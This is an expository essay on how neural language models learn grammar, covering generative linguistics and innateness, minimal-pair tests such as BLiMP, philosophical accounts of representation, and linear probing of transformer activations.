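# Interpreting what neural networks learn about grammar, without assuming an innate language faculty

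## Grammars, innateness and what a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words, or pieces of words, from the text around them. Nobody programs a grammar into it, but after training it produces sentences with very few grammatical mistakes. The numbers it computes in doing so carry information about grammatical structure, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. Interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, tries to find out what those numbers encode. Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from generative linguistics, which explains part of what people know about grammar by an innate capacity for language. That vocabulary fits language models awkwardly because they learn grammar from data, and it is an open question how much of a theory built around an innate capacity still applies.

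### What a generative grammar explains

Any speaker of English can tell that "the keys to the cabinet rattle" is well formed and that "the keys to the cabinet rattles" is not, though few could state the rule. Generative linguistics studies this tacit knowledge. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky defined a generative grammar as a system of rules that explicitly assigns structural descriptions to sentences. A structural description shows how the parts of a sentence combine, and thereby how a speaker understands it. It can be a phrase-structure tree, which groups words into phrases inside larger phrases, or a dependency tree, which attaches each word to another word. A grammar generates a sentence, in the mathematical sense of "generate", if its rules assign the sentence a structure. This definition does not describe the steps by which a person produces or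 understands the sentence in real time.

Chomsky accordingly separates competence, what a speaker knows of the language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands on a given occasion. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so performance is only indirect evidence of competence. Linguists disagree about how much to idealise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011) gives the example "Vehicles that engineers who car companies trust build crash every day", which puts a clause inside a clause inside a clause. Hardly anyone can follow it. The usual generative view is that the grammar allows the sentence but people's memory is too limited to process it. The linguist Fred Karlsson searched large amounts of text and found that nesting this deep was extremely rare. He found nothing deeper, and he sees no reason to call deeper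 nesting grammatical.

In 1986 Chomsky also distinguished I-language from E-language. An I-language is the linguistic knowledge inside one person's head. It is individual, internal and "intensional", which means that the particular rules matter and not only the set of sentences they yield. E-language is language outside the head, whether a set of sentences or a public language such as English. Chomsky regards only I-language as a proper object of scientific study. The encyclopedia's entry calls that dismissal of E-language highly biased, and points out that computational linguistics needs a public notion of language. Both notions apply to language models, since their training data are samples of public language, while the question of what they encode concerns an internal system.

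Every child acquires an I-language, and generative linguists hold that general intelligence would not be enough to do this. They posit a universal grammar, a set of innate, language-specific constraints on what a human grammar can be. Hornstein (1998), in *Noam Chomsky*, explains that people talk because they have dedicated mental structures, many of whose details are inborn, just as fish swim and birds fly because they have dedicated biological structures.

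### The poverty of the stimulus

The main argument for universal grammar starts from a gap between what children hear and what they end up knowing. The philosopher Gabe Dupre sets it out as a schema in *Innateness and Language*. Children acquire some piece of grammatical knowledge. They hear a certain body of speech and have certain general-purpose learning mechanisms, such as statistical inference. If those mechanisms could not extract the knowledge from that speech, something innate must have contributed. A further premise is that this contribution is specific to language. Without that premise, the argument shows only that learners have some innate structure.

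Chomsky's best-known example concerns English yes-no questions. In turning "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?", speakers move the auxiliary verb to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could settle on either of two rules: move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results only when the subject contains an auxiliary. Given "The man who is tall is in the room", the first rule yields "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which English speakers reject, and the second yields the correct "Is the man who is tall in the room?" Adults evidently follow the second rule. That rule has to refer to sentence structure, because a subject can be any length and a speaker can't find the main auxiliary by counting words. Linguists call the general principle structure dependence.

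Chomsky asserted that a person may go through much of life without hearing a sentence that decides between the two rules. He also held that the word-order rule is simpler, because it requires only the ability to go through words in sequence, whereas the structural rule requires notions such as subject and main clause. A general-purpose learner should then wrongly pick the word-order rule and make the corresponding mistakes, but Chomsky claimed that children never make them. He concluded that children must bring structure dependence, or something that leads to it, to the task.

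The argument depends on its empirical premises, and Dupre notes that Chomsky said little about what children actually hear or what rival learning mechanisms could do with it. Critics have attacked every step, arguing that linguists misdescribe the knowledge in question, that children's input is richer and general learning more powerful than Chomsky assumed, and that whatever is inborn also serves tasks outside language. Researchers have since given neural networks the same choice between rules in training tests, one of which *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) lists as HierQ.

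Another version of the argument depends less on how often children hear a particular construction. It starts from the fact that children hear what people say, but nobody tells them which sentences are impossible. English speakers agree without instruction that "Selim will sell his car and his bike" is fine and that "What will Selim sell and his bike?" is impossible. Linguists call a structure that blocks a question in this way an island. Dupre also stresses that rejecting nativism altogether requires answering the argument for every piece of grammatical knowledge, while the nativist needs it to succeed for only one.

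Both sides accept that some mental abilities are innate. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who has one of the most developed non-nativist accounts of language learning, thinks children are born with systems for recognizing patterns, paying attention, understanding other people's thoughts and collaborating. But he denies that any of these systems is dedicated to language. Dupre therefore counts a linguistic capacity as innate only if a learning system specific to language explains it and the learner's sensitivity to the environment does not.

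### What a transformer language model is

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network design from 2017. Its input is text split into tokens, which are whole words or fragments that need not match the meaningful parts of a word. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, receives "linguistics" as "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, and most interpretability work is based on activations.

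The individual computations are simple. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, describe the basic unit of a neural network as a function

σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the unit's inputs, w₁ to wₙ are adjustable weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A transformer adds attention, the step at which information moves from one token's position to another's. Each layer contains a number of attention heads; GPT-3 has 96 of them in each of 96 layers. For token i, a head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every token j up to and including i, with the weights summing to one, and returns the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector derived from token j's activation. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". A head that gives "keys" a large weight at the position of "cabinet" can carry the information that the subject is plural to the place where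 the network must predict the verb. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the designers add a separate signal for position.

The network uses the last layer's activation at each position to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random numbers and the predictions are no better than chance. During training, the network predicts the next token at each point in a huge quantity of text, and a program compares each prediction with the actual token and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nothing in this procedure specifies nouns, subjects or clauses. Some transformers learn instead to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, and Google's BERT is the most studied of these.

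"Without innateness" here means that the network starts training with no parse trees, no categories such as noun and verb, and no preference stated in terms of hierarchical structure. Researchers do supply such things to some models. For example, some of the models in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) assign probabilities to sentences together with their parse trees, and to score one sentence the researchers sum over as many as 300 candidate analyses from a separate parser. An ordinary language model gets only text. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is the nearest thing to an exception because engineers fix it before training begins, but it too comes from data.

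A learner with no built-in grammar still has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The two rules for questions fit the simple examples equally well, so a learner that goes beyond those examples has to favour one of them, whether or not its designers intended this. In a transformer, the possible sources of bias include the number of layers, the position signal, the procedure for adjusting weights and the attention mechanism, which gives direct access to distant words as well as near ones. None of these is specific to language, so on Dupre's two conditions a transformer has a good deal of built-in structure but no innate language faculty. That makes it closer to the child Tomasello describes than to a blank slate, though researchers dispute whether nativist explanations can apply to such a system at all.

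### The keys to the cabinet

The sentence "The keys to the cabinet rattle" illustrates what a network has to get right. In the sentence's dependency tree, every word except the root, the verb "rattle", is attached to another word, called its head. The head of "keys" is "rattle", and the head of "cabinet" is "keys".

| Word | Head | Distance from "rattle" in the string | Distance from "rattle" in the tree |
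|---|---|---|---|
| The | keys | 5 | 2 |
| keys | rattle | 4 | 1 |
| to | cabinet | 3 | 3 |
| the | cabinet | 2 | 3 |
| cabinet | keys | 1 | 2 |
| rattle | (root) | 0 | 0 |

"Cabinet" is next to "rattle" in the string but two steps away in the tree, while "keys" is four words away in the string but directly attached to "rattle" in the tree. (Some linguists make the preposition "to" the head of "cabinet", which moves "cabinet" one step further away but changes nothing else important.) English verbs agree with the head of their subject, so the tree gives the right form, "rattle". A rule that used the nearest noun would give "rattles". Psycholinguists call a noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, an attractor. People sometimes make agreement errors too when an attractor is present.

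### Minimal-pair tests

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used agreement to test neural networks. They studied LSTMs, an older design that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary of it. They first trained networks on about 121,500 Wikipedia sentences, explicitly to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. These networks erred in 0.83% of cases overall and in 17.6% of cases with four intervening attractors. They then tested a language model trained only to predict words, comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two forms of the verb. It erred in 6.78% of cases overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A Google language model with about a billion parameters assigned the wrong form a higher probability in 28.5% of cases with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues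 concluded that word prediction was an insufficient training signal for learning such dependencies.

Later results overturned that conclusion. As Linzen and Baroni recount, Gulordava and colleagues showed in 2018 that LSTMs trained only to predict words could reach high accuracy on long-distance agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Accuracy fell only mildly when the researchers replaced the content words with random ones of the same category, which made the sentences nonsensical and removed most clues from meaning. Transformers did even better. Millière reports that BERT scored almost perfectly on the 2016 task in a study by Goldberg, with no noticeable decline as the number of attractors increased.

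Such tests are instances of a general method. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and one not. The experimenter computes a score for each from the model's predictions,

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁),

and counts the pair as correct if the acceptable sentence scores higher. For "The keys to the cabinet rattle" and its faulty twin the first five terms are identical and cancel out. What remains is the probability of "rattle" against that of "rattles", plus that of any punctuation after it.

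One could also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, but Millière considers this unreliable because a correct reply also requires understanding the question and the word "grammatical". Dentella and colleagues found low accuracy when they questioned versions of GPT-3 this way. Hu and colleagues then presented the same material as minimal pairs, and the language models they tested scored at or near ceiling on most phenomena. Dentella and colleagues object that the comparison with people is unfair, since we cannot read probabilities from people, who judge a sentence outright without comparing it to another. This objection limits what one can say about how closely models resemble human judgement, but it has less force against the narrower claim that a model's probabilities track a grammatical contrast.

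The standard collection of minimal pairs for English is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. To build it, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for 67 contrasts and used a program to fill them with words, producing 1,000 pairs per contrast. The contrasts fall into 12 categories, from agreement to islands. One pair contrasts "Many girls insulted themselves" with "Many girls insulted herself"; another contrasts "Which bikes is John fixing?" with "Which is John fixing bikes?" Majority votes of 20 human raters matched the intended answers 96.4% of the time, and individual raters matched them 88.6% of the time. The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-2, scored 81.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

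The best transformers have since equalled or exceeded the human score in seven of the eleven BLiMP categories compared in *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 studies that appeared up to July 2025. Scores vary widely across models, however. Median accuracy is above 85% in every agreement category but below 75% for binding (the rules that link a word like "himself" to its antecedent), quantifiers, islands and several other phenomena where syntax and meaning interact. Work on other languages partly agrees with this. *MultiBLiMP*, one of the tests in *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026), covers two kinds of subject-verb agreement in 101 languages. On the Romanian benchmark *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which covers 50 phenomena, models also score high overall but have persistent trouble with binding and with questions that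 move a phrase out of a clause.

The method has known weaknesses. The number of tokens in a sentence tends to affect its probability, so *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses only pairs of equal token length. According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), templates often yield sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about implausible meanings. A sentence such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" is equally odd in both members of its pair, so the oddity should not favour either. The lack of variety is harder to answer, because a model could pass a thousand items by using a single regularity.

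### What a correct answer leaves open

A model that prefers "rattle" to "rattles" may have computed something equivalent to the tree, or it may have used a cue that happens to coincide with it. To measure how far such cues go, Linzen and colleagues trained networks that saw only the nouns of each sentence, in order. These networks still predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time, because in most English sentences the subject is the nearest noun. On sentences with attractors, their error rates rose to between 40% and 46%, against roughly 6% for the network that saw every word. A model that does well on sentences with attractors is therefore not relying on the crudest shortcuts, but high overall accuracy alone rules out very little.

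The BLiMP results include a similar check. Warstadt and colleagues ran a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it and so cannot represent a tree. It scored 61.2% overall, but on argument structure, which concerns the kinds of subject and object a verb allows, it reached 71.9%, ahead of one of the two transformers they tested. The gap was much larger on subject-verb agreement, where it scored 60.3% against GPT-2's 89.0%, so a good score on agreement is better evidence than a good score on argument structure.

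The clearest warning comes from *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (Kodner and Gupta, 2020), which re-examined an experiment by Prasad and colleagues based on syntactic priming, an idea from psychology. People who have just read a sentence with a certain structure find the next sentence with that structure less surprising. Prasad and colleagues trained LSTM language models a little further on one type of sentence, such as those containing a relative clause like "the cake that the baker baked". They then measured how much the models' surprisal, which is higher for less probable words, fell on new sentences. It fell more for sentences of the same type than for other types, which they took as a sign that the models represented the structures.

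Kodner and Gupta repeated the procedure with two baselines. One was an n-gram model limited to sequences of up to four words. The other used the original LSTMs but scrambled the words in the extra training sentences, which destroys the syntax and keeps the vocabulary. For six of the seven sentence types, each baseline showed a significantly larger effect within the same type than across different types. The n-gram model presumably learned local sequences such as "that the", and the scrambled-input model learned which words tend to occur together. The baselines' effects were smaller than those of the original models, but the experiment had set no threshold for how large an effect had to be to count as evidence of syntactic structure. Kodner and Gupta therefore showed that the test could not establish whether the LSTMs had such structure.

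This applies only partly to minimal pairs. Kodner and Gupta blame templates in general, since sentences from one template share regularities that natural text lacks. In the priming test, the models were also trained on sentences from the templates, which could produce a false positive. BLiMP involves no such training, so it avoids that problem, but both tests still need a baseline.

Better tests can rule out particular shortcuts, but no finite set of sentences rules out every alternative, and even complete agreement in outputs would leave the internal code undetermined. Linguists faced this problem long before language models existed. On Chomsky's conception, two people can have different I-languages that generate the same strings of words and even assign them the same structures. The philosopher W. V. Quine took that possibility as a reason to doubt that there is a fact about which grammar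 a speaker has in mind. Neural networks are easier to investigate in one respect, because researchers can record every activation while a network processes "The keys to the cabinet", then change those activations and see whether it still predicts "rattle".

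## What it means for a network to represent grammar

Researchers who study activations often conclude that a language model "represents" syntactic structure. The evidence needed to support that conclusion depends on what "represents" means, and the word has several established uses. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats language models as scientific models, which represent a target in the way a street map or a climate simulation does, and rejects the idea that their target is the structure of natural languages. Ruyant is discussing the model as a whole. Interpretability researchers claim that when a network processes "The keys to the cabinet rattle", some activation or pattern of activations inside it stands for the sentence's structure.

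In machine learning, the claim that a network represents grammar can mean almost nothing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that practitioners call essentially any causal step between a network's input and output a representation. By that usage, an untrained network with random weights has as many representations as a trained one.

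The claim can also concern either the structural descriptions of particular sentences or the grammar that assigns them. A network could encode the tree of each sentence it processes without encoding any rule, just as a pocket calculator adds correctly without containing a statement of the laws of arithmetic. The discussion below is mainly about structural descriptions.

### Trees as content and trees as structure

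The claim that language models have linguistic representations is trivially true on some readings of "linguistic representation" and trivially false on others. Buder-Gröndahl argues in *Linguistic representations in large language models* that the claim is informative only on a reading between these extremes, and that such a reading is harder to find than one would expect. In *The ambiguity of BERTology* (2023), Buder-Gröndahl distinguishes six readings, in two groups. In one group, the structural description is the content of an internal state, and in the other it is a property of the state itself.

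What a representation is about differs from how the representation itself is organised. The sentence "The barn is red" is about a red barn, but it has four words and may be written in black ink. Philosophers call the thing that carries the content, here the sentence, the vehicle. Similarly, a state inside a network could be about a syntax tree without being organised like one, or it could be organised like a tree without being about anything. To establish that a state is about a tree, a researcher has to show a relation between the state and something else. To establish that it is organised like a tree, the researcher has to show how the state is built and how later computations treat its parts.

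Philosophers of linguistics disagree about the same distinction in the human case. Georges Rey defends a content view, on which a speaker's grammatical competence consists of computations over representations of nouns, phrases and other linguistic entities. Rey adds that these entities do not exist, since nothing in a sound wave is a noun phrase. Mental states can still be about noun phrases, just as they can be about Zeus.

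Michael Devitt thinks that syntactic properties exist outside the head, in spoken and written sentences, which have them largely because of the conventions of the people who use them. He takes a grammar to be a theory of those sentences, not of anyone's psychology, and he denies that speakers must represent the rules they conform to. His view is the most convenient one for anyone who wants to say that a network represents syntax, because it locates syntax in the text on which the network trains.

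Chomsky uses "representation" in another way, to mean roughly "structure". When he attributes a phrase-structure representation to a speaker, the tree is an abstract description of how the speaker's language faculty has organised an expression. He does not mean that some state of the speaker is about a tree. John Collins, a philosopher who defends this usage, holds that there need not be anything that the representation represents.

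The definition of representation can settle whether a network represents grammar before anyone runs an experiment. If a structural description is by definition a state of the human language faculty, networks have none. They also have none if an activation must contain phrases as literal parts, because an activation is a list of numbers and no stretch of the list is the phrase "the cabinet". If a state has a structure whenever some mathematical mapping leads from the state to that structure, then the claim that networks represent grammar is trivially true. Even before a transformer's first layer does any computation, the vectors that enter it identify every token and its position, so one could recover the sentence from them and use a parser to produce a tree.

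Content readings have the same problem. If a state is about everything it carries information on, then the input vectors are already about the tree. But if being about a noun phrase requires something like a thought about noun phrases, few people would accept that a network represents them, whatever the experiments found. In *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, Buder-Gröndahl (2024) proposes an intermediate standard, that linguists' labels should be predictable from the network and also capture its internal architecture at a high level of abstraction. This is sensible, but it leaves open how to tell when a description captures the architecture, and Buder-Gröndahl suspects that networks may need their own explanatory terms.

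*Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) distinguishes syntactic structure from coding properties, the devices such as word order, function words and inflection that partly encode it. In the example sentence, the "-s" on "keys", the missing "-s" on "rattle" and the position of "to" are coding properties that are visible in the text, while the attachment of "keys" to "rattle" has to be inferred. Coding properties do not always determine the structure uniquely, so a network could represent them accurately without representing the tree.

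### Information, use and error

Jacqueline Harding takes a more practical approach in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Harding asks what a component of a network must do to represent a property, rather than first settling what trees are. Under Harding's three criteria, the component must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the component must be able to misrepresent the property. Researchers can test each criterion with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, work through similar tests for grammatical number, and their procedure works well for "The keys to the cabinet rattle". The property is the number of the subject, and the candidate component is the activation at "cabinet" in some middle layer, since the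 network must predict the verb from that position.

The standard measure of information is mutual information. Write z for the subject's number and R for the activation. Then

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is the entropy of z, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If half the test sentences have plural subjects, H(z) is 1 bit. Suppose a probe that reads only R names the right number 95% of the time and errs equally often in both directions. The uncertainty left after its verdict is

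−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

so R carries at least 0.71 bits about the number of the subject. A better probe might extract more.

This criterion is easy to meet. An activation that recorded only the number of the noun nearest the verb would carry much information about the number of the subject, because that noun is usually the subject. This is why the noun-only networks of Linzen and colleagues did so well. An activation can also carry information that doesn't affect anything the network does later.

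The second criterion deals with that possibility. The researcher removes or reverses the number information in R, leaves everything else in R as intact as possible, and lets the network continue. If the network now gives "rattles" a higher probability than "rattle", it was using the information. Damaging an activation will usually disturb the output somehow, so the kind of change matters too. If R represents plural number, shifting it towards singular should produce a singular verb, not a preposition or gibberish. Yetman makes the same point about a map of Toronto, arguing that someone who can use it only to soak up spilled milk is not using its information about streets.

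Yetman's account has four conditions that together are meant to be sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Robust" means that the behaviour survives small changes in the circumstances. For grammatical number, this suggests that the same alteration should work across sentences with different nouns, with more words before the verb, and perhaps when the next word to be chosen is "itself" or "themselves". The causal condition limits what a state counts as representing. A printed map carries information about the inks its printer had in stock, but it does not represent that information because the information doesn't help anyone find their way through the city.

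The third criterion is misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner hold that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong, because this separates it from a mere effect. For example, flies might usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, and bees might occasionally cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, its content is "fly or bee", and it is never wrong. The same difficulty arises for grammatical number. Suppose that the activation before the verb takes its plural value after plural subjects and occasionally after a singular subject followed by a plural attractor. One could say that it sometimes misrepresents the subject, or that it correctly represents "plural subject or distracting plural noun".

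If there is a standard that makes the first description right, researchers can investigate individual errors. Take the fragment "The key to the cabinets", which requires "rattles". A probe reads the subject's number from the activation at "cabinets", and the network separately predicts a verb. There are four possible combinations:

| Number the probe reads | Verb the network prefers | Likely explanation |
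|---|---|---|
| singular | rattles | Correct state, correctly used |
| plural | rattle | The state misrepresents the subject, and the network follows it |
| singular | rattle | The state is correct, but later processing ignores or overrides it |
| plural | rattles | The verb depends on something other than this state, or the probe is wrong |

In the second case, the researcher can also shift the activation towards the value that the probe classifies as singular. If the network then prefers "rattles", Millière and Buckner count this as defeasible evidence that the original mistake was a misrepresentation. They also point out that probes and interventions cannot supply the standard of correctness. An activation could pass both tests and still be just a link in a causal chain, with nothing it is supposed to indicate.

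### From one property to a whole tree

A single vector can easily hold grammatical number, which has two values, but a dependency tree involves every word of the sentence. One could test the tree's attachments one at a time, but on some theories a system represents a whole pattern of relations at once. Williams (2025) examines these theories in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. They start from a structural correspondence, which pairs internal states with external items so that relations among the states preserve relations among the items. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. In a rat's brain, for example, place cells in the hippocampus fire when the animal is in particular locations. Cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections, so the pattern of connection strengths mirrors the pattern of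 distances on the ground. In several models of navigation, the rat plans routes by activating these cells in sequence while it stays where it is.

A syntax tree inside a language model could work in a similar way, without any single activation having to stand for it. The network would have a corresponding structure if the distances between its activations for the words of a sentence, under a suitable measure, ranked in the same order as the distances between those words in the tree. The structural probe, a widely used technique, tests for this kind of pattern.

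However, correspondences are easy to construct. Given any six distinct vectors, one for each word in the sentence, one can define a relation by listing which of the fifteen pairs of words the tree connects. The vectors then correspond perfectly to the tree, and the same method would make them correspond to any other tree on six words. This objection goes back at least to 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman raised it about theories of physics. Restricting the relation to something natural, such as distance, helps but does not remove the problem.

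According to Williams, a real correspondence is not a representation if it is a coincidence or a side effect of another correspondence that the network uses instead. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the activations BERT and two similar models compute for colour words modestly mirror the perceived similarities among the colours. Williams notes that the networks may be using only the statistics of how people use colour words, which happen to resemble the colour space. A correspondence with a sentence's tree could be a side effect in the same way. Words close together in the tree also tend to be close together in the string, and a verb and its subject often make a familiar pair, so activations that mirrored word order or familiarity would partly mirror the tree too. Sentences in which these measures disagree are more informative. In the example, "cabinet" is nearer to "rattle" in the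 string, but "keys" is nearer in the tree.

Theorists therefore require that the system exploit the correspondence, and Williams divides this requirement into two parts. One is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the internal relation itself. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their hues might happen to correspond to something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to hue, so the hues represent nothing. Similarly, if tree distance is encoded as distance between activations, some later step has to depend on that distance, not just on each activation separately.

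Williams's closest example of such sensitivity is an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the network added a particular vector that turned a would-be answer of "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same vector in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but it failed less often for the grammatical relation between a verb and its past tense. This suggests that a constant offset between activations can affect the computation. It doesn't show that distances can too, and Williams insists that researchers must establish sensitivity separately for each kind of relation between activations.

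The other part is success relevance, which means that the system's success at some task must depend on how well the internal structure matches the external one. Williams imagines that distances among states in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those internal distances, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies. For syntax, relevant evidence would be that a network makes more agreement errors on sentences where its internal distances differ more from distances in the syntax tree. Researchers would still need an intervention to show that the mismatch causes the errors, because difficult sentences could cause both independently.

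A network may represent grammatical number and tree shape in different forms. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* against looking for a single vehicle or a single format, since a network may contain several of each. For example, the subject's number could be a direction in one vector, while attachment could be a set of relations among many vectors. Failing to find the tree in one format is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

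### Whether training can supply a function

The criterion of misrepresentation and the requirement of success relevance depend on some standard for what an internal state is supposed to do. Naturalistic theories of content usually base that standard on the state's function, which in biology comes from history. Frogs today snap at small black moving things because such things were usually flies, which fed the frogs' ancestors. On Shea's account, as Williams presents it, this history determines what counts as success, so a frog that catches a pellet has made a mistake, because catching pellets played no part in stabilising the behaviour.

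Shea includes natural selection, learning from feedback and contributions to a system's own persistence among the processes that can stabilise behaviour in this way. A function therefore does not have to be innate. A disposition has one if it exists now because of what it achieved earlier.

Training a language model seems to meet this condition. Each time the training text continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "rattle", the weights shift to make "rattle" more probable there. If an activation that tracks the subject's number helps to raise the probability of the right verb, these shifts tend to preserve and strengthen the weights that produce the activation and those that respond to it. After many sentences, the activation exists partly because it tracks the subject's number. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make the general argument that this sort of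 selection pressure during learning gives functions to a model's internal states. Millière and Buckner apply the idea to syntax, arguing that predicting the next token well requires keeping track of the syntactic roles of earlier tokens.

The argument applies only to states that training kept because they helped the network perform its task. Other information survives training only because nothing removed it, and on this account that information represents nothing, even if a probe can read it easily.

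A network trained to predict tokens may still have states that are about subjects. Sceptics can object that the network has learned only to predict tokens, so its states are only about tokens. Millière and Buckner call the general form of this inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but nobody concludes that a frog's visual states are all about offspring. A network may come to predict verbs by tracking subjects, just as the frog's ancestors came to have descendants by catching flies.

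The objection is right, though, that the objective affects what counts as an error. Williams illustrates this with a language model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" after the government has quietly moved the capital to Kraków. "Warsaw" is now the wrong answer to a factual question, but it is still a correct prediction of what people write. Suppose, similarly, that most writers choose the wrong verb form after some long and confusing type of subject. A network that predicts their mistake succeeds by the standard of its training, even though a linguist would mark the sentence as ungrammatical. In Chomsky's terms, training on text sets a standard taken from performance, while a structural description belongs to a theory of competence. The two agree about "The keys to the cabinet rattle" because writers usually get such sentences right. Where they disagree, the functional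 account does not support the linguist's verdict about what the network should have represented.

A second objection, from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, is that next-token prediction is the wrong kind of objective to give internal states the function of tracking anything outside text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a related point with a thought experiment. A very clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their signals and begins to answer them. It can respond plausibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that further training on human preferences rewards models for qualities such as factual accuracy, which gives their states functions that involve the world. They add that even training on text alone may do this in limited domains.

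Bender and Koller's argument is compatible with a text-only model's representing the formal properties of language, but whether this makes grammar an easy case depends on the earlier dispute about where structure is. If Devitt is right, syntactic structure is a property of the text, and the octopus has access to it. If Chomsky is right, the structure is in the castaways' heads and the signals show only its coding properties, so it is as much outside the cable as the coconuts are. Even on Chomsky's view, though, the link from structure to text, while indirect, is much tighter than the link from coconuts to the word "coconut". Williams observes that people constantly talk about things that are absent, past or fictional, which makes the occurrence of a word a poor sign of the thing it names. A writer can mention coconuts when there are none nearby, but can hardly write a fluent sentence without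 giving it some structure.

Yetman instead objects that theories like Shea's tie representation too closely to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to deny that this person has a map. A defender of such theories can answer that a state's history fixes its content, so later misuse does not cancel it. On this view, an activation that acquired its role by tracking the subject's number would still represent number even if an engineer rewired the later layers to choose the wrong verb every time. This answer does not cover a state that has never contributed to any success, so the two views still disagree about that case.

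The most difficult problem for the functional account is choosing among contents that fit the same history. An activation that favours "rattle" might have the function of indicating that the subject is plural, that the nearest noun is plural, or that a plural verb is likely to come next. On Shea's approach, the right content is the one that explains why training stabilised the activation. In sentences with attractors, the subject is not the nearest noun, so these sentences can decide between the first two candidates, provided that they were common enough in training to have shaped the activation. The third candidate is harder to exclude because it concerns what the activation leads to, not what it comes from. It would be less plausible if altering the same activation also changed the network's choice between "itself" and "themselves" after a past-tense verb such as "rattled", which has the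 same form in the singular and the plural. Biologists can rarely replay the history that gave an animal's states their functions, but researchers can retrain a small language model from random weights without the attractor sentences and see whether the activation still follows the subject.

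## Decoding grammatical structure from activations with probes

Harding's first criterion for representation is that a component of the network must carry information about a grammatical property. Researchers usually test this with a probe. The simplest probes detect one property of one word, and more complex ones reconstruct most of a sentence's dependency tree.

### Training a linear probe

To probe for the number of the subject in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet rattle", a researcher first chooses a layer of the network and a word at which to read it, such as the last word before the verb. The researcher then runs the network on several thousand sentences, records the activation at that word in each, and labels it "singular" or "plural". The labels usually come from a treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists have annotated with their grammatical structure. The probe is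 trained only on these activations and labels, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

A linear probe computes

P(plural | h) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, b is a single number, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations. The probe measures how far an activation lies along that direction and classifies the subject as plural beyond a certain point. To predict parts of speech, the probe learns one such vector for each category (noun, verb, adjective and so on) and picks the category with the highest score.

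The researcher then tests the probe on sentences not used to train it. The choice of sentences matters. Reading the number of "keys" from the activation at "keys" is easy, since the word itself gives the answer. A fair test of reading the subject's number at "cabinet" needs many sentences with attractors, because the nearest noun is usually the subject. Similarly, most words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so a probe can do well by identifying the word, and only ambiguous words like "rattle" show whether the activation reflects the context. A useful baseline is therefore the same probe trained on the vectors that enter the first layer, before any information has moved between words. Another is the same probe trained on a network with random weights.

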